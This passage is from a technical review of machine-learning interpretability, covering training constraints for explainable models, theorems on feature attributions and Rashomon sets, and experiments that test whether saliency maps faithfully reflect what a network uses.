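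The penalty gives the expert at most some assurance that the network ignores certain inputs, and does not make the network readable. Even that assurance is incomplete, because a gradient reflects only small changes. In the digit experiment, the training squares had just ten shades, one for each digit. A network's response to shade could in principle be flat at each of these ten values and jump between them. Such a network would satisfy the penalty completely while still using the square to identify the digit. Nothing suggests that this happened, but only a test with changed squares can rule it out.

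Barbiero and colleagues extended the idea in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Their version penalises any direction in which the output changes but none of the named concepts does, so it needs no list of irrelevant inputs. For one output and one concept, the penalty is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. It is zero if the output changes only when the concept does, and 0.75 if the gradients are 60 degrees apart. They admit that this constraint, too, holds only near the points where training applied it.

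In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) penalised the number of steps needed to follow a prediction, which is closer to what a reader wants. Their method, tree regularisation, fits a decision tree to the network's own predictions and uses the average number of tests the tree applies to a patient as the penalty. The penalty is therefore larger when it takes a deeper tree to match the network's behaviour.

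The count changes in jumps as the network's weights change, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the count from the first network's weights, using about 100 pairs of weights and the tree lengths they produced on real datasets. They kept updating the estimator because old examples became misleading as the weights changed. They describe this as workable for networks with hundreds of units, which covers the clinical models they had in mind but is tiny by present standards.

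In tests on treatment data for sepsis and HIV, tree regularisation reportedly produced networks that are easier to simulate by hand without losing predictive power. However, the reader follows a decision tree that approximates the network, not the network itself. The penalty counts the tree's questions but does not measure how often the tree and the network agree. Because the software also prunes the tree, a short tree could be a poor copy of the network. Rudin's objection to stand-in models still applies wherever the two disagree. Tree regularisation is best understood as changing the model to make a post-hoc explanation of it more accurate.

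### Training on masked inputs

Another way to prepare a model for later explanation is to train it on incomplete inputs. The purpose is a better erasure test of attributions. If a network has only ever processed complete sentences, a changed prediction may simply be its reaction to a strange input. Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, made missing words familiar. While adapting a language model to a classification task, they left half of each training batch intact and hid a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in the other half. The loss stays the same, but the model now has to minimise it on both kinds of text:

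$$\text{average loss on whole texts} + \text{average loss on texts with random gaps}$$

Training on texts with missing words improves the test of attributions, though the model's calculations remain as opaque as before. Because such texts are no longer unlike the training data, researchers can compare attributions by how much the prediction drops when they remove the top-ranked words.

The drop measures how much information a word adds to the others, which is related to how the model used the word but is not the same thing. A model that minimises this loss learns to make the best prediction it can from whatever words remain. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing one of them barely changes the prediction, even if the model relied on that word when it had the whole review.

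### Leaving part of the model opaque

Recent designs accept that some of the network will remain a black box and try to control where it sits. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, build networks whose output is always a weighted sum of readable features:

$$\hat{y} = a + \sum_j \pi_j(x)\, z_j$$

A linear model uses the same weights for every input, but here a deep network computes new weights $\pi_j(x)$ for each image, and the features $z_j$ can be the pixels. The weighted features add up exactly to the prediction, so the weights provide an attribution without approximation or a reference input.

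An exact sum can still be uninformative. The network might recognise a cat by some unknown route and then put large weights on arbitrary pixels to reach the correct total. Lobet and Chiaromonte observed something like this. A version with a very simple final stage for producing the weights classified synthetic images accurately, but its weights picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Versions whose final stage built up the weights as a spatial image did much better. A buyer can therefore be told truthfully that "the explanation produces the prediction" even when the model's explanations are uninformative.

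In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues split the model into two parts. A readable part predicts from named concepts through a simple formula, and an unrestricted network, called the residual, adds whatever the concepts miss. If the two parts are trained together, the residual may quickly fit the answer through some easy cue and leave the readable part little to learn. To prevent this, they train the readable part on its own loss and block the residual's gradients from reaching it. The readable part then ends up exactly as it would have without the residual, and switching the residual off recovers it.

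With this construction, one model can contain a fully readable part and also predict as well as an unrestricted network, but the extra accuracy comes from the residual, which nobody can read. They conclude more broadly that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, which the construction does not establish. Suppose the concepts give a patient log-odds of −1, a risk of 27%, and the residual adds 2, which raises the risk to 73%. A doctor can follow every step to 27% but has no explanation for the rest. The doctor can still see that the residual decided this case, which would not be visible in an ordinary black box.

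## What theorems say about attributions and about the cost of constraints

Like every ordinary black box, a residual that nobody can read still needs a post-hoc explanation. Theorems can partly establish what such an explanation reveals. They can also show when a transparency constraint must reduce accuracy and when it may improve it.

### Attributions and behaviour near an input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, do not in general show what would happen if a feature changed a little. People often read them this way. For example, if income gets a positive score in a loan model, an applicant may conclude that earning more would help, but the score alone does not support that conclusion.

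Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier for both methods:

$$\sum_j \text{score}_j = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the reference inputs}$$

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear attribution method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. In an additive model of mortality, for example, the score for age depends only on the curve for age.

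When a model depends on only one feature, these two properties determine the feature's score. Take $f(x) = 10x(x-1)$ with a reference input of 0. The output is 0 at both $x = 1$ and the reference input, so the score at $x = 1$ must be 0. But the slope, $20x - 10$, is 10 at $x = 1$, and raising $x$ to 1.1 would raise the output to 1.1. Integrated gradients gives 0 because the slopes along the path run from −10 to 10 and cancel. The upside-down curve $-10x(x-1)$ also gets a score of 0 at $x = 1$, where its slope is −10, and so does a model that always outputs 0. Someone who knows only the score therefore can't tell whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

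The problem comes from the reference input, here $x = 0$. Suppose a model outputs 0 at $x = 1$ and rises with a slope of 10 around that point. Its score is 0 minus its output at the reference input, so the score is 5 if that output is −5, and −5 if that output is 5. A flexible model can have any output at 0 regardless of how it behaves near 1, so any score is compatible with any local behaviour.

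Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who must decide from the scores alone which of two descriptions fits the model near $x$, such as "rising" or "falling". The user's rule has a lowest success rate among rising models and another among falling models. They prove that these two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives one half for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary over an interval around $x$, with some reference inputs outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. Standard reference inputs usually satisfy this, including most of those that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists, such as all zeros, the population average or a sample of training data. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple bent lines outside it. Neural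 networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not. For a linear model, the score is the weight times the distance from the reference input, which gives the slope exactly.

Because the success rates are worst cases, the theorem doesn't show that scores are usually wrong. A rule could be right about every network that training produces and still fail this standard because of one unusual network in the class. The theorem does show that the axioms behind SHAP and integrated gradients don't by themselves guarantee anything about local behaviour. Only experiments on trained networks can show how often the scores are misleading in practice.

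Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result about averages. Consider the curves $ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and suppose the reference inputs average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1. At $x = 1$, the score then has the wrong sign for 29% to 31% of the curves. Bilodeau and colleagues include higher powers too and put the figure between a quarter and a half, but they omit the condition that the reference inputs average 0, and the result can fail without it. If the only reference input is 0.8, the sign is wrong about 2% of the time, because a score measured over such a short distance behaves much like a slope.

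The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because gradient scores are not complete. For small enough changes to one feature, the gradient distinguishes models that respond from models that don't. SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee this however small the change, because their scores still depend on the model's behavior at the reference inputs. The gradient can be unreliable for larger changes, as in the earlier example of a function that goes flat.

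Bilodeau and colleagues criticise, among other uses of SHAP, an analysis of cancer trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs features with a range of values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference can still fail. Suppose dropping criterion A improves the result by one point when criterion B applies and worsens it by one point when B does not. SHAP averages the two effects and gives A a score of zero.

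The proposed remedy is to skip the scores and query the model. To test whether a watermark on an X-ray matters, a researcher can randomly change its pixels many times and watch the output. If the model ignores the watermark, the output will never change, so there are no false alarms. If some setting of the pixels does change the output, and the output cannot change faster than a known rate, then nearby settings also change it, and enough random queries will find them. In one example, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when ten pixels each vary by up to 5%.

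The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. With the same settings, one pixel would take five queries and twenty pixels about 200 million. Querying therefore works well for testing a specific suspicion about a few features, but it requires the model's owner to allow thousands of runs. It does not replace a heatmap for someone who does not yet know what to suspect.

### Rankings of correlated features

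An attribution can describe one model correctly and still change when the hospital retrains it. The reason is that many models may fit the same data about equally well. The formal definition of a Rashomon set, for a class of models and a tolerance $\theta$, is:

$$\{\, f : \text{loss}(f) \le \text{lowest loss in the class} + \theta \,\}$$

Loss here is measured on the training data. If the best model is wrong about 20% of patients and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong about at most 21%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

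Suppose a hospital's records contain the same blood test twice because two databases each supplied a copy. One model multiplies the first copy by 2 and ignores the second, and another model does the reverse. The two models make the same prediction for any given patient, but an accurate explanation would identify the first copy as the most important feature in one model and the second copy in the other.

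Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a theorem on this observation. They call a ranking of features faithful to a model if it puts one feature ahead of another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking has no ties (completeness in SHAP is a different property). No ranking of the two copies can have all three properties. A complete ranking must put one copy ahead of the other. If it is also stable, it puts the same copy ahead for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that uses only the other copy.

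The proof assumes only that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The assumption holds for duplicate features. They also derive it for interchangeable features, meaning features that could be swapped without changing the statistics of the data, provided that training involves some randomness and has no built-in bias toward either feature. Each feature is then relied on more in half of the models, so any fixed ranking of the two is wrong for the other half. They acknowledge that the step ruling out exact ties is informal.

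The theorem applies to pairs of features whose relative use varies from one good model to another. Correlation alone does not guarantee this, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it does. For example, age and grey hair are correlated, but if only age affects the outcome, then with enough data every accurate model will rely mainly on age, and a single ranking can suit all of them.

Caraker and colleagues also use further axioms to predict how unequal the attributions will be. For boosted trees, the axioms are that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that the feature the first tree picks absorbs the signal the two features share. If the correlation is $\rho$, the favoured feature's attribution should be $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, which is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations at that correlation, the ratio ranged from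 1.3 to 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1.1, but the deepest trees gave 2.2. They describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Lean confirms that the formulas follow from the axioms, but not that real software obeys the axioms.

The core theorem applies equally to transparent models. Lasso is a regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short formula. If the data contain two copies of a blood test, weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the same predictions and the same penalty of 2. The objective scores them equally, so the choice depends on details of the software. With two nearly identical tests, it can depend on chance differences in the sample. A doctor can correctly read from the formula that this model doesn't use the second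 test, but next year's version may leave out the first test instead.

Caraker and colleagues' further claim that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group at any correlation above zero is too strong. If two features with a correlation of 0.5 contribute equally to the outcome, a Lasso with plenty of data and a moderate penalty will keep both, with equal weights. Penalising the squares of the weights instead can also remove the instability for duplicate features. The penalty is then 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so training always picks the equal weights. This makes the ranking stable, but the features tie and the formula is longer.

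Their own remedy also accepts ties. It retrains the model many times with different random seeds and averages the absolute SHAP scores. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal averages, and a statistical test declares a tie if the remaining difference could be noise. For features that do differ, the number of models needed to keep the risk of a wrong order at 5% is about

$$2.71 \times \left(\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

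where the gap is the difference between the two average scores and the noise is how much that difference varies between models. If the gap is half the noise, 11 models are enough. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the gap was about 0.15 times the noise, which calls for about 120.

An averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the hospital runs only one of those models. If that model uses the blood test from the first database and that database fails, a report that the two copies are tied won't help. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this difference and, for debugging, recommend also reporting the deployed model's own scores, with a warning that they are unstable.

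### Approximation error and estimation error

The dispute about accuracy can also be stated in terms of Rashomon sets. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability trade off when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and the size of the trade-off is the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model anyway.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analysed this price without having to define interpretability. They assume only that someone has sorted a class of models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, and that training picks the interpretable model with the fewest errors on the training data. The expected error of any trained model on new patients then splits into two parts:

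$$\text{error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which training would find with unlimited data. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because training on a limited sample produces a different model. A transparency constraint cannot reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error by keeping the model from fitting noise.

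How much smaller the estimation error can get depends on the size of the class. A standard measure of that size is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules that call patients high-risk above some cutoff on a single test has a VC dimension of 1. It can label one patient either way, but with two patients it can never label the one with the lower result high-risk and the other low-risk. For a class with VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $n$ patients, the estimation error is at most roughly a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

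An invented example shows what follows. Suppose the best readable model is wrong about 12% of patients and the readable class has a VC dimension of 10. The best unrestricted model is wrong about 8%, and the unrestricted class has a VC dimension of 250. If the estimation error is $0.2\sqrt{d/n}$, the total errors are:

| Patients | Readable class | Unrestricted class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% + 2% = 14% | 8% + 10% = 18% |
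| 4,000 | 12% + 1% = 13% | 8% + 5% = 13% |
| 100,000 | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% | 8% + 1% = 9% |

The constraint prevents four errors in every hundred predictions with 1,000 patients, but causes about three with 100,000. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that researchers who find that a constraint lowers accuracy and those who find that it raises accuracy can therefore both be right. For the same reason, a result from one small hospital may not hold for a national database, even for the same disease and variables.

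Actual estimation error can be far below the formula's upper limit. A class with an enormous VC dimension may still behave like a small class on the data that occurs in practice. The limit also tightens when a class contains a nearly perfect model, because estimation error can then shrink like $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 patients would give an estimation error of 2.5% for a class with a VC dimension of 250 that contains a nearly perfect model, and 3.2% for a class with a VC dimension of 10 that does not. A constraint that restricts the choice to the second class would make both kinds of error worse. This is more likely when the inputs nearly determine the answer than when the answer depends heavily on chance.

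A constraint can also reduce accuracy by making a good model too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules made of three alternatives, such as "(fever and cough) or (low oxygen and over 65) or (confusion and fast breathing)". Even if some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can reliably find an accurate one, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But every such rule can be rewritten as a list of conditions that must all hold, and an algorithm can find rules of that form efficiently. The example becomes eight conditions, beginning with "fever or low oxygen or confusion" and "fever or low oxygen or fast breathing". With 20 yes-or-no features, the algorithm has to consider 64,000 possible conditions, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to follow. The longer form also needs more data, since its accuracy guarantee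 requires a number of patients that grows with the cube of the number of features. For the readable form, that number grows only in proportion to the number of features.

Dziugaite and colleagues assume that models are sorted into interpretable and uninterpretable independently of the training sample. A limit of five inputs, fixed in advance, meets this condition. The condition fails if a doctor looks at ten fitted models and keeps the one that seems most sensible, because the same chance features of the sample that shaped the models can influence the choice. They leave this case as an open problem, although it is close to the recommendation by Rudin and others that experts choose from a pool of good models.

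### From many good models to a simple one

The two-part formula shows that a constraint does little harm to performance when the best readable model is nearly as good as the best model of any kind. But it gives no way to tell whether such a readable model exists without searching for one. Rudin's argument that a large Rashomon set probably contains a readable model is meant to provide a way. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) develops this argument in detail. It measures the abundance of good models by the Rashomon ratio, the Rashomon set's share of the whole class.

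Semenova and colleagues' easiest theorem to picture treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include one, and the best model in the sample will then come close to the best in the class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models for the same near-certainty. Semenova and colleagues call the set-up artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random, but they suggest that simple models may be spread fairly evenly among complex ones.

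Real ratios are far too small for this argument to work directly. In their experiments on 38 public datasets, they estimated the ratio for decision trees with seven levels of questions, counting a tree as good if its error rate was within five percentage points of the best. The ratios they describe as large are around $10^{-37}$ per cent. The earlier example of a risk score using five of 100 features had about 7.5 trillion possible cards. If that many models were drawn at random from a class with a ratio this small, the chance that even one was good would be about one in $10^{26}$. When simple models do predict well on such data, the reason must be something other than how many of them there are.

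A very large Rashomon set can also lack simple models. Suppose ten genetic markers occur independently, each in half of all patients, and a disease develops exactly when an odd number of them are present. Any rule that uses nine or fewer markers is right only half the time, because a marker it leaves out can always reverse the answer. The markers have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model that is wrong about any ten of these is still more than 99% accurate. There are over $10^{23}$ such models, but none is a short rule or a shallow tree. A designer who allowed rules about odd and even counts would have found a readable model at once, so whether the set contains a simple model depends on which forms of model the designer counts as readable.

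Semenova and colleagues exclude cases like this with two conditions. The loss must change only gradually as the model changes, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.28 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the nearest simple model is close enough that the loss can rise by at most 0.02, its loss is at most 0.30, which is within the tolerance, so it belongs to the Rashomon set.

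The conclusion requires only the best complex model and its simple neighbour, so it would hold even if few other models were good. A larger Rashomon set implies that it contains more simple models, but the conditions already imply that it contains at least one. The conclusion therefore depends on whether simple models come close to complex ones, which is nearly what the theorem was supposed to establish.

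Close approximation can require a very complex model when there are many variables. One approximation result the paper cites concerns functions that are constant within each of $N$ boxes, much like the leaves of a decision tree. With $d$ variables, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes twice as many boxes for one variable but 1,024 times as many for ten. A class of trees that can closely approximate every smooth function of ten variables therefore includes trees too large for anyone to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

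As a practical shortcut, they suggest running several standard algorithms and looking for a simple model if all of them perform about equally well. On the datasets with the largest Rashomon ratios, five algorithms came within about five percentage points of one another. This is useful advice, but two of the five were logistic regression and a single decision tree. If those do as well as boosted trees, we already have a fairly simple model, and the open question is whether an even shorter one would do. The shortcut helps less when the simple algorithms do worse, because the task may need a complex model or the list may lack the right simple form, and the comparison doesn't show which.

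### Noisy outcomes

Medical outcomes often depend on events that no record contains, and this may explain better than sheer numbers why simple models do well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a chain of effects that begins with noise in the outcomes. Their definition of noise covers both clerical errors and chance events, such as whether someone released from prison finds a job.

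If a model is wrong about 10% of patients and chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model will appear wrong 26% of the time. The variance of its errors from patient to patient rises from 0.09 to about 0.19, so a sample of a given size measures its quality less precisely. Training is then more likely to pick a model that looks good only on the sample. An analyst who checks models on held-out patients will notice that it does worse there and switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one. Semenova and colleagues prove this last step for decision trees under certain conditions, and they observed it for trees or linear models on all 19 datasets they examined.

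The same noise reduces the benefit of complexity. In the earlier invented example, the best readable model was wrong about 12% of patients and the best unrestricted model about 8%. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, these error rates become 27.2% and 24.8%, and the difference falls from 4 points to 2.4. The unrestricted class would then need about 11,000 patients to match the readable class's accuracy, up from 4,000, even if the estimation error stayed the same.

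Experiments support parts of the chain. When Semenova and colleagues added artificial noise to four datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell. On 12 datasets, the number of sparse trees in the Rashomon set rose on average as they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes. They also introduce a measure of how much good models differ in their predictions, but they prove only that an upper limit on the measure rises with noise, so the measure itself may not rise. They say the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

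The paper concludes that it is wrong to expect black boxes to be more accurate in noisy fields such as medicine and criminal justice. The theorems do not prove this. They explain why a complex model loses its advantage when the sample is small relative to the noise, but a larger sample can restore that advantage. Noise also does not make the underlying pattern simple. If chance reversed 20% of the outcomes in the ten-marker example, the correct rule would still be right 80% of the time, and every rule that used nine or fewer markers would still be right only half the time.

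## Experiments testing whether post-hoc attributions are faithful

The impossibility theorems for attributions concern worst cases, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how often heatmaps of its own network will mislead. Experiments can provide that estimate, but to judge whether an attribution is right, a researcher has to know what the network relies on, which is what the attribution is supposed to reveal. Most experimenters therefore change the weights, the inputs or the training data in a way that should have a predictable effect on a faithful explanation.

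### Randomising the weights

A network's weights store everything it learns in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change any saliency map that explained the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised image networks layer by layer from the output down and compared each new map with the original. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

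Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero during backpropagation, failed the weight test. Its pictures are much cleaner than those from plain gradients, but they stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the Guided Backprop pictures looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a network.

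With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference input. If that input is black, a black pixel scores zero in any network, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map whether or not the network has learned anything. The bright areas of the map therefore partly reflect the original image.

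*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses an extreme case to show that passing the randomization test is weak evidence of faithfulness. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for independent noise, so an explanation made of pure noise would get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well. In a different test, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

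Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing computed from them can respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark in the map whatever the upper layers' weights are. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change when only some layers are randomized. The argument doesn't apply to Guided Backprop, whose maps hardly changed even when the lower layers were randomized too.

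In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise an objection that does cover that case. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so maps for a trained and an untrained network might both correctly highlight it. They built tasks where the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

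Yona and Greenfeld show through examples that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on the weights, but they don't report a success rate. This is only mildly reassuring for a user, because on an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, the map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. The map for such a photograph is therefore not evidence of what the network learned.

### Removing the top-ranked features

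A more direct test is to hide the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and see how far the prediction falls. But the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, which can itself make the prediction fall. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

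If the model is not retrained after pixels are removed, a poor attribution can look good, because hiding almost any large set of pixels lowers accuracy. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

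The remove-and-retrain benchmark tests attribution methods on images. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better attribution. Across three datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Two variants of it, one that squares the scores before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

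These results are weaker evidence against the attributions than they seem, because retraining changes what is tested. The new network's accuracy depends on what information is left in the images, while a faithful attribution should show what the original network used. For the invented pneumonia network, a faithful attribution would highlight the scanner mark. If a researcher removes the mark from every image and retrains, the new network may learn to use the lungs and do nearly as well, so the benchmark would give the faithful attribution a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one being explained and that redundant inputs can hide an effect. They respond by testing several levels of removal, which helps only if some level removes all the redundant inputs.

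*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example in which a faithful method scores worse than an unfaithful one. Suppose an image has two independent pixels and the correct label always equals the first. One model relies on the first pixel, and another, useless model relies on the second. A faithful attribution identifies the pixel each model uses. For the useless model, removing that pixel leaves the first pixel intact, so the retrained accuracy stays perfect, which counts against the attribution. An attribution that always selects the first pixel, whichever model it is explaining, gets the best possible score for both.

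Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing method did so in 74. A variant of the benchmark designed to be more robust had the same weakness. The likely reason is the shape of what gets removed. With photographs of birds, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained:

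| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Choosing a rectangle of pixels and choosing scattered pixels both ignore the network being explained, but the rectangle scores far better as an attribution on the benchmark. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle may remove a whole object, such as a bird. This may also explain some of the success of the two SmoothGrad relatives, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects when other methods removed pixels all over the image. It also weakens the case against plain gradients, whose scattered pixels are easy to fill in even if the network relies on them.

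Removing input features without retraining tests the original model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Retraining after removal fixes this but tests a different model. Training the original model on partly hidden inputs, as Madsen and colleagues did for language models, avoids both problems. But this must be done before anyone needs the explanation, so it can't be used on a network that a hospital has already bought.

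### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also train a network to rely on a feature they choose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, altered hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. A network trained on these images can use the artefact as a shortcut. To check whether it did, they added the artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% switched to the class with the artefact. They treated a network as normal if the figure was below 10% for every artefact.

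The researchers compared the faulty networks with normal ones. When the tester knew about the artefact and looked at images containing it, attributions picked out the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blurred background. When the images didn't contain the artefact, the explanations did not conclusively distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. There were also false alarms, in which the map of a normal network highlighted an artefact that didn't influence its predictions. False alarms are to be expected from methods that partly trace the contents of an image, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

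Adebayo and colleagues then gave dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad attributions, some saw other kinds of explanation and some saw only the predictions. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, no explanation was effective for spotting the faulty models. Among those who had been warned, only one method helped, and only with visible artefacts. It measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

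The failure could lie in the heatmaps or in the people looking at them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the person with a classifier. For each type of artefact, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then sorted explanations of the remaining 60 by whether the network used the artefact. From heatmaps alone, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, on images from the affected class that did not contain the artefact.

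Heatmaps can therefore contain traces of a shortcut that people usually can't see. But the classifier had 70 examples of networks with the shortcut it was looking for. A hospital that doesn't know what is wrong with its network has no such examples, so the result doesn't yet give it a way to use those traces.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity scores used in the earlier study. They made one set of ideal heatmaps, which highlighted the artefact whenever a network used it, and another of random noise. For the case where the tester doesn't know the artefact, the measure gave 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Because these scores are so close, the measure provides poor evidence that real explanations fail. The study with 200 people doesn't depend on this measure, so the weakness doesn't affect its result.

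Planted rules can also reveal problems in how people apply an attribution method. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. Some of the planted rules fired if either of two triggers was present. SHAP recovered the link between the two triggers in 57% to 82% of cases when applied to the probabilities, and in 89% to 100% when applied to the log-odds. When a probability is near 100%, even a large change in the log-odds barely moves it. A rise in the log-odds from 5 to 10, for example, moves the probability only from 99.3% to 99.995%. The model and the method were the same in both runs, so a poor attribution may result from a setting the user never considered.

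Attributions have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. They helped DeGrave and colleagues (2021) find shortcuts in networks meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, much as heatmaps helped Zech and colleagues notice the metal tokens. This is compatible with the experiments on planted shortcuts, because a tag or a token is visible in the images under inspection, and an expert who sees it highlighted knows that it has nothing to do with the disease. A blur or a difference in image processing is much harder to notice.

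### Clinical tests

Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps for chest X-rays by comparing them with outlines that radiologists drew on the images. A simple score for the match is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 squares of a grid and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

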